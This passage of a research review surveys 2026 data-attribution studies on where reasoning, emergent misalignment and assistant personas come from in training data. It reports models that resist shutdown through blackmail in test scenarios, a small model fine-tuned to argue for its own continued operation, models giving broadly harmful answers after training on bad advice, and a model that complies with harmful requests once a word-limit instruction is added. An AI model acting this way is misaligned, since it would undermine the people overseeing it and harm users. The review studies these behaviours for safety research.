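AIME is an American school competition with 30 problems a year, so doubling the 2024 score means solving three more problems. The opposite mixture should have made the model worse at mathematics, yet it also beat the original on both AIME tests. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the two mixtures tied on AIME 2025 at 23.3%, ten points above the original. The evidence that hard mathematics caused the gains is therefore weak. The programming result is more reliable, because LiveCodeBench has about 400 problems and one mixture scored above the original and the other below, though with the larger model they were only 1.7 points apart.

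Kou and colleagues also deleted individual sentences from the worked solutions and recalculated the influence. Passages that try another approach after reaching the right answer had a positive influence on both subjects, larger than that of passages that check for errors. Training without any of these passages lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 73.8% on MATH500 and from 33.8% to 32.0% on LiveCodeBench. Some of the loss could come from training on shorter solutions. Still, the result suggests that subjects can share general working habits as well as methods for a particular type of problem.

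The scores for single words are a reason for caution. In mathematics, the most influential words include "Wait", "However" and "Therefore", but also openings such as "Okay, so I". Kou and colleagues suggest that these openings help the model begin to reason. But they are also typical of DeepSeek-R1's style, so an example can score highly by making that style more likely.

This study can't show whether reasoning draws on few examples or many. Each example's score is an average over a sample of problems, so an example that helps a lot on one problem can score the same as one that helps slightly on all of them.

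### Social reasoning and the regions of a corpus

Matlin and colleagues studied questions about people rather than mathematics, and pretraining rather than fine-tuning. They used OLMo3-7B, a successor to the OLMo 2 models, and 5.68 million documents from its public training corpus. A classifier had assigned each document one of 24 topics, such as literature or health, and one of 24 formats, such as news article or tutorial. The researchers took 10,000 documents from each of the 576 combinations of topic and format, wherever there were enough.

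Matlin and colleagues chose four sets of multiple-choice questions to separate subject matter from type of ability. SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge tests reasoning in science. Two sections of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, test knowledge of the social sciences and of science and technology. They calculated each document's score with TrackStar, this time including the attention layers, and averaged the scores within each category because individual scores were too noisy.

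An invented example shows why averaging can help. Suppose two categories contain 10,000 documents each, and every document has an influence score of +1 or −1. In the first category, 5,200 documents score +1, compared with 5,000 in the second. It is almost impossible to tell a document's category from its score. But the first category averages 0.04 and the second averages 0, a gap nearly three times as large as its standard error. All the net influence comes from the first category, although no document in it stands out. So influence can be spread across many documents and still be concentrated in one region of the corpus.

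The two reasoning tests, SocialIQA and ARC-Challenge, draw on different categories, whereas they should draw on similar ones if reasoning had a common source whatever the subject. Across the 576 categories, SocialIQA's averages correlate at only 0.22 with those of ARC-Challenge, and at 0.06 and 0.09 with those of the two knowledge tests. The other three tests correlate much more closely with one another, at up to 0.86. The paper gives the lowest of these correlations as 0.76 in some places and 0.53 in another, but only 0.53 is consistent with its summary statistic.

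The positive influence for those three tests is concentrated in technical documentation, while for SocialIQA it is spread more evenly across topics and formats. ARC-Challenge is a reasoning test, so at this level too, the split between concentrated and diffuse influence doesn't match the one between facts and reasoning.

#### One unusual category

SocialIQA's most influential category combines the topic of literature with the format of customer support. According to Matlin and colleagues, it consists of short book-club questions and answers. Its average is 16 standard deviations above the mean for all categories, and this category alone accounts for 44% of the variance in SocialIQA's profile. Without this category, the three low correlations would rise to between about 0.34 and 0.37, and SocialIQA would still be the outlier, but a less extreme one.

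The book-club category also affects the study's other main result, that social and scientific subjects are further apart for reasoning than for knowledge. Matlin and colleagues compare the average influence of each topic on the two tests in a pair. The largest gap is 0.91 standard deviations for the reasoning pair, in literature, and 0.63 for the knowledge pair, in software development. But the book-club category contributes about 0.75 of the 0.91. Without it, the largest gap for reasoning is 0.67, in travel, only slightly above the largest gap for knowledge.

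It is also doubtful whether the pattern applies to social reasoning in general. HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), an interactive companion to the study, describes SocialIQA as an outlier in a comparison that also includes nine other social tests. For one of those tests, on what the people in a negotiation want and believe, eight of the ten most influential categories are technical documentation.

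*How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), an article by Ai2, the institute that develops the model, reports that dialogue-rich writing influenced both reasoning tests more than the knowledge tests. This overstates the book-club category's influence on ARC-Challenge. Its average influence there is negative, though less so for questions the model answered correctly than for those it got wrong.

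Averaging removes random noise, but not errors that affect a whole category in the same way. Documentation about industries such as mining and farming ranks first for both knowledge tests, including the one on social science. Such documents seem unlikely to supply facts for that test, so their format may matter more than their content.

Because of the equal sampling, the averages indicate which kinds of text help most per document, not which kinds the model learned most from. The book-club category contains 34,000 of the roughly 1.1 billion classified documents, while creative writing about literature contains 10.7 million. Each creative-writing document could have a three-hundredth of the influence of a book-club document, and the two categories would still contribute about equally in total. The classified documents also leave out the corpus's dedicated collections of code and mathematics,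 so the study can't be used to check the 2024 finding about code.

### Making the model forget

Matlin and colleagues followed the attribution with an unlearning test. They trained the finished model to become worse at predicting chosen documents. For each topic, they trained one copy of the model to unlearn the 200 documents with the most influence on a test, and another to unlearn 1,000 random documents from the same topic. They repeated this three times. The table gives their figures for how much more accuracy the model lost from unlearning the influential documents than the random ones.

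| Test | Median extra loss, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

On SocialIQA, forgetting the influential documents did clearly more damage than forgetting random ones, even though the random sets were five times as large. On ARC-Challenge it did slightly less, so the test supports the scores for only one of the two kinds of reasoning. Matlin and colleagues report that the selective damage also appeared in two other open models, but the influential categories differed from corpus to corpus.

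Unlearning documents is weaker evidence than retraining the model without them. Unlearning roughly reverses the parameter change that gave a document its high score, so if the scores are accurate, we should expect some loss in performance whatever the model originally learned from those documents. Like the tail-patching test for facts, it tests the scores more than how the model acquired its abilities.

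In a further experiment, forgetting documents about social life lowered accuracy on questions about hints, social blunders and non-literal remarks by 24 points (95% interval 11 to 38) compared with a control. Forgetting documents about science lowered it by less than 1 point. Though imprecise, the first estimate suggests that the ability to answer such questions depends on a particular part of the corpus. The experiment did not rely on close agreement with the influence scores, but across all topics the damage from forgetting had almost no correlation with them.

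### Reasoning beyond these tests

None of these studies removes a procedure from a whole pretraining corpus and retrains a large model, as researchers have done with facts. That would be hard because, as Sindlinger and colleagues point out, a model may acquire an ability by combining things it learned separately, in which case no filter can isolate the ability's source. For example, a model could learn to find slopes from pages about subtraction, division and coordinates, even if every page about slopes were removed.

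Matlin and colleagues used questions with short answers, so the scores provide little evidence about what helps a model work through a problem step by step. The 2024 study traced worked solutions, but only to simple arithmetic and algebra problems, far easier than those leading models could solve by 2026. A long proof may not have the same kinds of sources as a two-step sum.

These studies also don't cover reasoning that a model learns by reinforcement learning, where it attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained in three stages after pretraining: worked examples, comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Its developers report gains at every stage. In the last stage, the model learns from its own writing, which changes as the model improves,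 so there is no fixed collection of documents to score.

Scoring the successful attempts would explain only part of the result, because the scores wouldn't show what enabled the model to produce them. The fine-tuning study by Kou and colleagues has a similar gap. They trace a smaller model's reasoning to solutions by DeepSeek-R1, but their scores don't cover how DeepSeek-R1 itself learned to reason, which was partly through reinforcement learning.

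## Which fine-tuning examples produce a persona? Attribution studies of 2026

The 2023 study traced single behavioural answers, such as one refusal to be shut down, in models that had only been pretrained. In 2026, several groups studied traits that a model acquires during fine-tuning. A fine-tuning dataset is small enough for researchers to score every example, remove the highest-scoring ones and retrain the model.

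Many of the 2026 attribution studies examined emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad examples of a narrow kind makes a model behave harmfully in general. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after fine-tuning models on code with security flaws, and others have since produced it with wrong medical advice. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on wrong advice about careers, cars and education. They tested the models with unrelated questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, or how to help a child who may have swallowed a battery.

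Training on good advice about the same subjects has no comparable effect, so further training alone doesn't explain the harmful answers. A common explanation is that the bad examples make the model more likely to imitate a harmful character. The model can predict wrong career advice by imitating someone who gives bad advice about everything, and it then answers other questions as that character too. This explanation leaves open whether the character already existed after pretraining.

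### From one answer to a trait

A simple fact usually has one right completion, but a trait can appear in many different answers. Tracing one of those answers to its training examples also finds examples that influenced its wording and topic. *Concept Influence* gives an example from a model trained on extreme opinions. Asked how to get revenge, the model recommends a weapon from the black market and also mentions identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. When the researchers grouped the training examples by theme, ordinary influence functions gave the highest scores to themes that have little to do with violence, such as legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

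One remedy is to combine many answers. Paulo and colleagues asked a fine-tuned model 44 questions and collected ten answers to each. Another language model rated every answer from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9 (totally aligned). The researchers then subtracted the question's average rating from each answer's rating and used the difference to weight that answer's gradient.

Suppose four answers to a question receive ratings of 1, 2, 8 and 9, with an average of 5. To measure misalignment, each answer is weighted by the average minus its rating, which gives 4, 3, −3 and −4. A training example that raises the log-probability of all four answers by 0.1, perhaps by teaching fluent English, scores zero because the weights cancel. An example that raises only the two bad answers by 0.1 scores 0.7. The calculation removes effects that good and bad answers share. Rankings based on half of the questions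 worked about as well as rankings based on all of them, so the rankings don't seem to depend much on the particular questions.

*Concept Influence* addresses this problem by replacing the answer's probability in the influence formula with the strength of a persona feature, a direction v in the model's internal activations that tracks a trait such as "evil". If a(x) is the vector of activations at one layer for a text x, then v · a(x) measures how strongly the trait is active. The score then estimates how much a training example z strengthens the trait's activation, instead of how much it raises the probability of particular words. For the revenge question, the leading themes became historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality, and they came mainly from the harmful training examples.

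This is no cheaper than an ordinary influence function. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds, compared with 1,161, without counting the time to estimate the curvature. The researchers derive faster methods by dropping parts of the formula. First, they replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, which ignores differences in curvature. Next, they ignore how the parameters connect the activations for the training example to those for the test question. This leaves

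−v · ∇ₐL(z)

which measures how far training on the example would push its own activations in the direction of the trait. They approximate that push by comparing the training answer y with the answer y′ that the model would currently give to the same prompt:

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

This is the projection difference, which takes 142 seconds. Leaving out the model's own answer gives the vector filter, v · a(x, y), which takes 57 seconds but can give a high score to an example from which the model has little left to learn. If the training answer has a projection of 3 and the model's own answer has 2.9, the vector filter gives a score of 3, while the projection difference is only 0.1.

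The researchers tested these methods on four datasets in which half the examples were harmless. Removing the examples with the highest concept-influence scores reduced the "evil" trait more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. The methods that need less computation also did well when the training data resembled the test questions. They were less reliable on a dataset of mistakes in school mathematics, where the vector filter sometimes failed entirely. A method can do well in this test largely by separating bad examples from harmless ones, which is easier than ranking the bad examples.

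### When every example is bad

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong advice about one subject, in a single pass. They trained only an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model. Before this training, more than 95% of the model's answers to the test questions were acceptable. After training on wrong career advice, about 45% were misaligned (rated below 3 by the judge).

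They ranked the examples with EK-FAC, removed 20% of them and retrained the model. For comparison, they also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that estimates how harmful a text is. They trained 12 models for each condition, one for each combination of four random initialisations and three data orderings.

| Career examples removed | Misalignment rate after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
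| Random 20% | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| 20% that WildGuard rates most harmful | No significant change |
| 20% that WildGuard rates least harmful | About 47% |

Removing a random 20% of the fine-tuning examples hardly changes the misalignment rate, though it would fall by 9 points if every example contributed equally and their effects added up. The remaining examples therefore make up for the loss. Removing the most influential examples lowers the rate by only 5 points, while removing the least influential raises it by almost 10, presumably because they dilute the others. Repeating the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant makes almost no difference.

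Some examples might dilute the effect because the advice in them isn't really bad. In one of the most influential examples, a paralegal who wants to work in tech is told to learn outdated programming languages or get a certificate in typewriting. In one of the least influential, a business analyst moving into sales is told to read about negotiation and practise pitches with friends.

Influence correlates moderately with how wrong and overconfident the advice is. But when Paulo and colleagues chose examples by these qualities, the misalignment rate changed less than when they chose by influence. They say they have no convincing explanation for what makes an example influential. Part of the explanation may be that influential examples teach wrong career advice more effectively. Models trained on the least influential 20% of examples gave misaligned answers on careers slightly less than 80%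 of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset.

Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples into ten equal groups by influence and trained separate models on each group. The most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than a random tenth did, and the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower. The rates for the groups in between generally but not perfectly followed the ranking. This is evidence against the misalignment coming from a small set of decisive examples among thousands of irrelevant ones.

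An example's influence also depends on the model being trained. Ten other models, from the Qwen and Llama families, all became misaligned on the same data, but the examples' influence rankings differed between models. For car advice, the rank correlation between most pairs of models was 0.3 to 0.6. For careers and education, it was sometimes negative. Two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation explains only part of the disagreement. Removing examples from OLMo's training data generally worked best when they were chosen using OLMo's own scores. A list of the examples "responsible" for a persona therefore describes how one model responds to a dataset, and may not hold for another model.

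### Sufficient examples and necessary ones

Paulo and colleagues also trained models on small parts of the dataset. With a random 5%, or 295 examples, the misalignment rate was slightly higher than with all 5,900. The rate ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which 5% they selected.

A single pass over 1% of the data produced little misalignment, but this is a poor test of whether so few examples can be enough, because 59 examples give only about four parameter updates and the training schedule takes ten to reach its full learning rate. When the researchers repeated the examples to match the number of updates in the full run, the most influential 1% produced most of the effect and the least influential 1% produced very little.

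So training on a few of the examples is enough to produce the trait, but removing any small set of them does not eliminate it. Suppose any 295 of the 5,900 examples were enough. The dataset would then contain 20 separate groups that could each produce the trait alone, and preventing it would require removing more than 5,600 examples. The real examples are less interchangeable than this, but the same reasoning explains why training on 5% can have a large effect while removing a random 20% has almost none.

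The rest of the training data also affects whether a few examples are enough. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. They then used several methods to choose which half of the mixture to remove.

| How they chose the 6,000 to remove | Finance examples left | Misalignment rate |
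|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| At random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| A probe (a classifier trained on activations) | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| A language model as judge | 163 | 0% |

The researchers detected no misalignment with 163 risky examples among 5,837 harmless ones. The numbers are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and colleagues, who used different subjects and tests, but the 295 examples that were enough in the career study had no harmless ones alongside them. The table also shows that misalignment depended on more than the number of bad examples left. The probe left almost as many as EK-FAC, but misalignment was less than a quarter as common, so the probe must have been better at finding the examples that contributed most to it.

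### A side effect of preference training

Researchers had deliberately put bad examples in all these datasets. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) instead traces a harmful behaviour that arose during the ordinary training of OLMo 2 7B. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, this model refused certain harmful requests. Its developers then trained it on about 378,000 preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, an accepted answer and a rejected one. Afterwards, it still refused the plain requests but often complied if they came with a formatting instruction. For example, it never agreed to a plain request for a message spreading false information about a competitor, but it complied 95% of the time when the prompt added "no more than 50 words".

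Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, collected 150 prompts with this pattern. For each prompt, the researchers subtracted the model's activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer, then averaged the results into one direction. They also subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted answer in every training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the direction. In the top pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful prompt and the rejected answer refused.

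Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and repeating the preference training reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs instead reduced harmful answers by 78%, but slightly worsened the model's performance in mathematics. Both changes also made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. The ranking cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for using a language model as judge. However, both alternatives did better when Goodfire removed only a small number of pairs.

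These results show that researchers can find an important source of an unplanned behaviour, but here that source was 30,000 pairs, or 8% of the dataset, and more than a third of the behaviour remained without them. Twenty language models had written the data, and Goodfire achieved a larger reduction, 84%, by dropping every pair with an answer from any of four of them. Despite this large reduction, the choice of those four is uncertain because each ranking method selected a different set.

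### When removal works no better than chance

Rosser and Lee used the finance mixture to check their methods before applying them to ordinary data. For the main experiment, they fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples from its developers' dataset. They studied seven behaviours, including presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples and retrained the model.

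Removing targeted examples usually worked no better than removing examples at random, whether the examples were ranked with EK-FAC, activations, probes or a language model. Refusal was the main exception. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing a targeted 10% of the examples did not make the model validate feelings any less.

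Rosser and Lee suspect that fine-tuning often brings out an assistant persona the model already has, along with that persona's habits. As evidence, they found that training only on programming problems also produced most of the behaviours, though not refusal. If almost any assistant data can bring out the persona, no particular examples are necessary. Their shortened training may exaggerate the effect. Their model gave usable assistant answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the developers' finished model, so differences in behaviour may partly reflect whether it acted as an assistant at all.

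*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) examines why removing fine-tuning data so often has little effect. An earlier Google DeepMind update had reported that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than later stages, without claiming this for other models. In the June paper, the researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with answers from a finished Gemini model, and the new model sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. When they instead used answers from the OLMo dataset to the same prompts, the model largely did not.

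About 540 of the prompts led to role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with the OLMo answers removed the blackmail, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. So whether examples are necessary depends on what takes their place. If they are missing, the model can generalise from the remaining Gemini answers, whereas replacement answers teach it to behave differently.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested whether influence scores could still identify useful examples to change. They mainly studied abstention, declining to answer when a question has no reliable answer. For four open models, they ranked the fine-tuning examples by influence using EK-FAC and selected 2.5% from each end of the ranking. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping the prompts but replacing the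 answers with abstentions consistently increased abstention, and replacing them with direct answers decreased it. Both effects were larger than when random examples were rewritten.

They then repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 7B with refusals of harmful requests. The table gives scores on HarmBench, which tests such refusals. The unmodified model scored 0.841. The influential examples are those that EK-FAC predicted would strengthen refusal.

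| Change to 2.5% of the examples | Influential examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite the answers as refusals | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite the answers to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of examples expected to strengthen refusal weakened it slightly. Rewriting those examples to comply halved the refusal score. But rewriting random examples had about half as large an effect, and on another test of harmful requests the two selections scored almost the same, at 0.334 and 0.346. Choosing examples by influence can therefore make rewriting more effective, though much of the change comes from the new answers.

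This only partly answers the objection that influence scores often do no better than chance. It shows that the scores can find prompts where a different answer would change the model a lot, but not that the original answers caused the original behaviour, because the rewritten answers also teach the model something new. Luo and colleagues point out that their method suits behaviours with a clear opposite, such as refusing and complying, but a persona may not have one.

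### Teaching a model to argue for its survival

Researchers can also write the fine-tuning data themselves. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) did this to test whether a behaviour generalises better when the examples give a reason for it. They began with a formatting habit, putting the final answer in a box. A model trained on boxed answers to mathematical problems boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other questions. When every training answer began by stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. But an opening sentence that didn't mention boxes also raised it, to 62.5%, and the researchers can't explain why.

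For self-preservation, they used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,362 answers to prompts about topics such as shutdown, replacement and whether the assistant is alive. GPT-4.1 wrote the answers, following instructions to treat continued operation as a central value but leave final authority with humans. It then rewrote them to make the reasons for continuing more explicit, such as unfinished work and the loss of accumulated context. In a further version, another model removed the first-person preferences but kept the practical recommendations.

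The researchers tested each model in 36 simulated conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar events. The version with the most explicit reasons produced the strongest self-preservation. In one conversation, the model was a help-desk assistant during an account migration, and the user repeatedly asked for a short incident note. The model recommended keeping itself available. The judge gave this 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, though the model neither refused an instruction nor deceived the user.

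De la Fuente and Conmy acknowledge that this isn't a clean comparison of training with and without reasons. When asked whether it wants to keep answering questions, the assistant in the explicit version says that it does and that it values continuity. In the version without first-person preferences, it says that continuing is useful and would preserve context. Both answers favour continuing and give reasons. The experiment still shows that 1,362 examples are enough to make a small model argue, in new situations, that it should keep running. The researchers didn't score or remove individual examples, so they don't know how many were needed.

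Traits from fine-tuning may not survive further training. In a related test, De la Fuente and Conmy took a larger Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned on answers about impermanence, which had made it less likely to misbehave out of self-interest. They then trained it on harmless, unrelated examples. At the worst point, it had lost 88% of the improvement. A version that had also trained on synthetic documents before the fine-tuning lost at most 39%. They ran this comparison only once, but it suggests that what a model learns before fine-tuning affects how well a trait lasts.

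## What pretraining text contributes to personas and self-preservation, 2026

In the 2023 study, science fiction and essays about AI were among the top sources for a refusal to be shut down and a plan to make paperclips. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text gives a finished assistant a lasting tendency to behave this way. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, pretrained on different amounts of text about AI.

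### An extra 1% of text about AI

The baseline model trained on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text, mostly web pages. For a second model, Tice and colleagues removed text about AI, along with negative portrayals of intelligent machines and other non-human beings, such as the computer Hal. This removed about 9% of the corpus, which they replaced by repeating other documents.

The remaining two models trained on the full corpus plus 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total. These documents include news articles, lectures and science fiction, and in them an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. It makes the harmful choice in one model's documents and the responsible choice in the other's.

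The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios, told it that it was an AI assistant and offered it two actions in each. The misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, would serve many different goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, so the results on those show whether the effect extends to new situations. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

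| Pretraining text | Questions covered by the documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| 1% extra, AI behaves badly | 51 | 40 |
| 1% extra, AI behaves well | 9 | 6 |

Each pair of options appeared in both orders, so guessing would give 50%. The baseline model had only a slight preference for the aligned action, and the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour had none. The six-point increase is weak evidence that such stories make a model misaligned, particularly as there was no increase on the other questions. The drop to 9% and 6% is much more convincing. The drop also shows that the model learned something more general than what to do in the situations it had read about.

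Removing text about AI helped too, which suggests that some of the AI text in an ordinary corpus is harmful. But the filter removed neutral and technical writing as well as stories about dangerous machines, so the result doesn't show whether science fiction was responsible.

All four models then went through the same fine-tuning, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. With a general instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. That gap of 25 points was down from 36 before fine-tuning. The model pretrained on extra stories of bad AI behaviour also ended up better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly.

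These figures measure the effect of a category of text, not of single documents. The set about well-behaved AI contains roughly 7.5 million documents, and the drop from 45% to 9% is a change of 2.1 in log-odds. If every document had contributed equally and the contributions simply added up, each would account for a change of about 0.0000003 in log-odds. The experiment can't show whether the whole set contributed evenly or a few thousand documents produced most of the drop.

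There is some evidence that many of the documents were redundant. In another version, the researchers added only 500 million tokens of the synthetic text, in a final stage that made up less than 1% of training. After fine-tuning, this model's misalignment rate was only two points higher than that of the model trained on ten times as much synthetic text, spread throughout training. But the timing also differed, and what a model learns at the end of pretraining is less likely to be overwritten.

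The researchers trained only one model per condition. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 36 points but could explain one of six. The models also only had to choose the responsible option in a one-paragraph scenario, which is much easier than behaving responsibly over a long task that models of this size can't carry out.

### Stories for a Claude model

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a more complicated behaviour in larger models. In a fictional test scenario, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, considered three explanations. The first was that the safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, and the second was that training for other abilities might have produced it as a side effect. The third was that the safety training, which consisted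 almost entirely of ordinary chats, might not have covered situations where the model acts through software tools. In those situations, the model would fall back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story.

They favour the third explanation. To test it, they trained a base model on 14 million tokens of invented stories about AI systems that behave well, and then on ordinary chat transcripts. This model misbehaved significantly less than one trained on the transcripts alone, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% with a larger collection of stories and documents about the principles Claude should follow.

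In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name doesn't change what the AI would gain from sabotage, but it should matter if safety training has attached good behaviour to a particular character.

These experiments show that stories can reduce blackmail, but better stories might offset a tendency that came from something other than stories. Kutasov and colleagues also argue against the first two explanations, noting that misalignment declined during reinforcement learning even in a model without the extra documents. But that run used only tasks designed to teach harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about the second explanation, which concerns training for abilities such as coding.

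### Early persona directions

If an assistant's character comes partly from pretraining, a model should already represent such characters before fine-tuning. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of character traits in 17 snapshots of OLMo 3 7B taken during pretraining. They had each snapshot continue descriptions of a person with a trait, such as wanting to harm others, and of a person without it. They used the average difference in activations between the two as a direction for the trait, then steered a model by adding this direction to its activations while it wrote.

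The first usable directions appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, and they could make the final, fine-tuned assistant more evil, more flattering or ruder. Their cosine similarity to the directions at the end of pretraining was only about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. "Evil" reached full strength early, while humour had barely emerged by the end.

For OLMo 3, 0.22% of pretraining is more than ten billion tokens, or millions of web pages. If the early data was representative of the corpus, almost any sample of that size would probably have been enough to form a direction for evil, so the direction is unlikely to depend on a few special documents. The study doesn't identify which documents produced it.

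### Villains in a stand-in corpus

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to find what kind of text such directions come from. They studied four open models using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many thousands of features, only a few of them active at a time. The text that activates a feature gives a clue to what it represents.

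The researchers fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and separately on good advice on the same subject. They listed the features that were more active after training on the bad advice, chose about 30 per model that seemed relevant to misalignment, and steered the original models with them. About one feature in five produced misaligned answers while the model remained coherent.

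The strongest feature, in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, normally activates on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Steering with it made 62% of the answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. The strongest features in the other models made between 16% and 35% of answers misaligned. Features picked at random from the same lists almost never had this effect.

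Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated these features on average. Descriptions of fictional villains, often from fan sites, ranked highly, as did stories of domination and first-person accounts of abuse. A mocking tone activated the features related to sarcasm in texts on almost any subject.

This ranking shows how strongly a finished model responds to a document. It doesn't measure influence, which is how training on the document changed the model or would change it. A new story about a villain can activate a feature strongly because the model was already trained on thousands like it. For the same reason, training on one more might change the model very little.

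Vetter and colleagues also used web pages from the public OLMo 3 corpus as a substitute for the four models' training data, which the developers haven't published. Some of the top documents may never have been in that training data, in which case they can't have contributed anything. The researchers acknowledge both problems and describe their results as showing the kind of content that may have shaped the features.

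They also tested whether this content could make a model misaligned. For each of three features, they selected 1,000 high-ranking documents, had a language model write a question for each, and cleaned up the text. Fine-tuning on these pairs produced misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, in a run where another 32% of answers were incoherent.

They then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. After training on these synthetic pairs, up to 10.8% of answers were misaligned and few were incoherent. The pairs also had this effect on Gemma 3, although a different model's feature had selected the documents. Its highest rate was 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for synthetic pairs based on random documents. The subject matter therefore contributes to the effect, but so does the question-and-answer format or something about the way language models write.

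The human-written documents may still have had an effect in pretraining. Fine-tuning an assistant to answer questions with web pages damages its ability to answer, which may hide any change in character. In pretraining, the model learns to predict such pages as documents, long before it is trained as an assistant. Vetter and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that fine-tuning attaches a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role instead of creating a new one. Synthetic data would then be an efficient way to select that persona, not a source of new content.

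### Removing and adding a persona

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether misalignment needs a persona structure that already exists in the model. The only model tested, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, read the same answers twice, first with an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and then with one that described the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, any difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. The main differences define a small set of directions, known as a subspace. The subspaces for four unrelated subjects, including medicine and programming, overlapped hundreds of times more than random ones would.

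Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the shared subspace from its activations. The rate of misaligned answers was 0%, compared with 27.7% after normal fine-tuning and 27.5% when he removed a random subspace of the same size. When he added the subspace to the original model without fine-tuning, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

The second result is clearer because, in the first, removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice. The removal may have blocked that learning and not just its spread to other subjects. In the second, Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that was already misaligned, and only about a third of the misalignment disappeared.

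The experiment doesn't show where the subspace came from either. Qwen's developers had already trained this model as an assistant, and that training could have created or sharpened the subspace. The early directions in OLMo 3 make it plausible that the subspace came from pretraining, but they come from a different model and method.

### Many documents to build, a few to select

Together, these studies suggest the hypothesis that a great many pretraining documents first teach a model to imitate all sorts of characters, and a much smaller set of examples then selects one of them as the assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out a version of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model* and trace it to several earlier writers. They argue that a model treats each training example as evidence about what sort of character would give that answer.

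An invented calculation shows how a few examples could have a large effect. Suppose a model gives a probability of 1% to an author who is reckless about everything and always gives bad advice. Any other author has a 5% chance of being bad at each subject, independently of the others. If the model sees bad medical advice, the probability of the reckless author rises to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 17%

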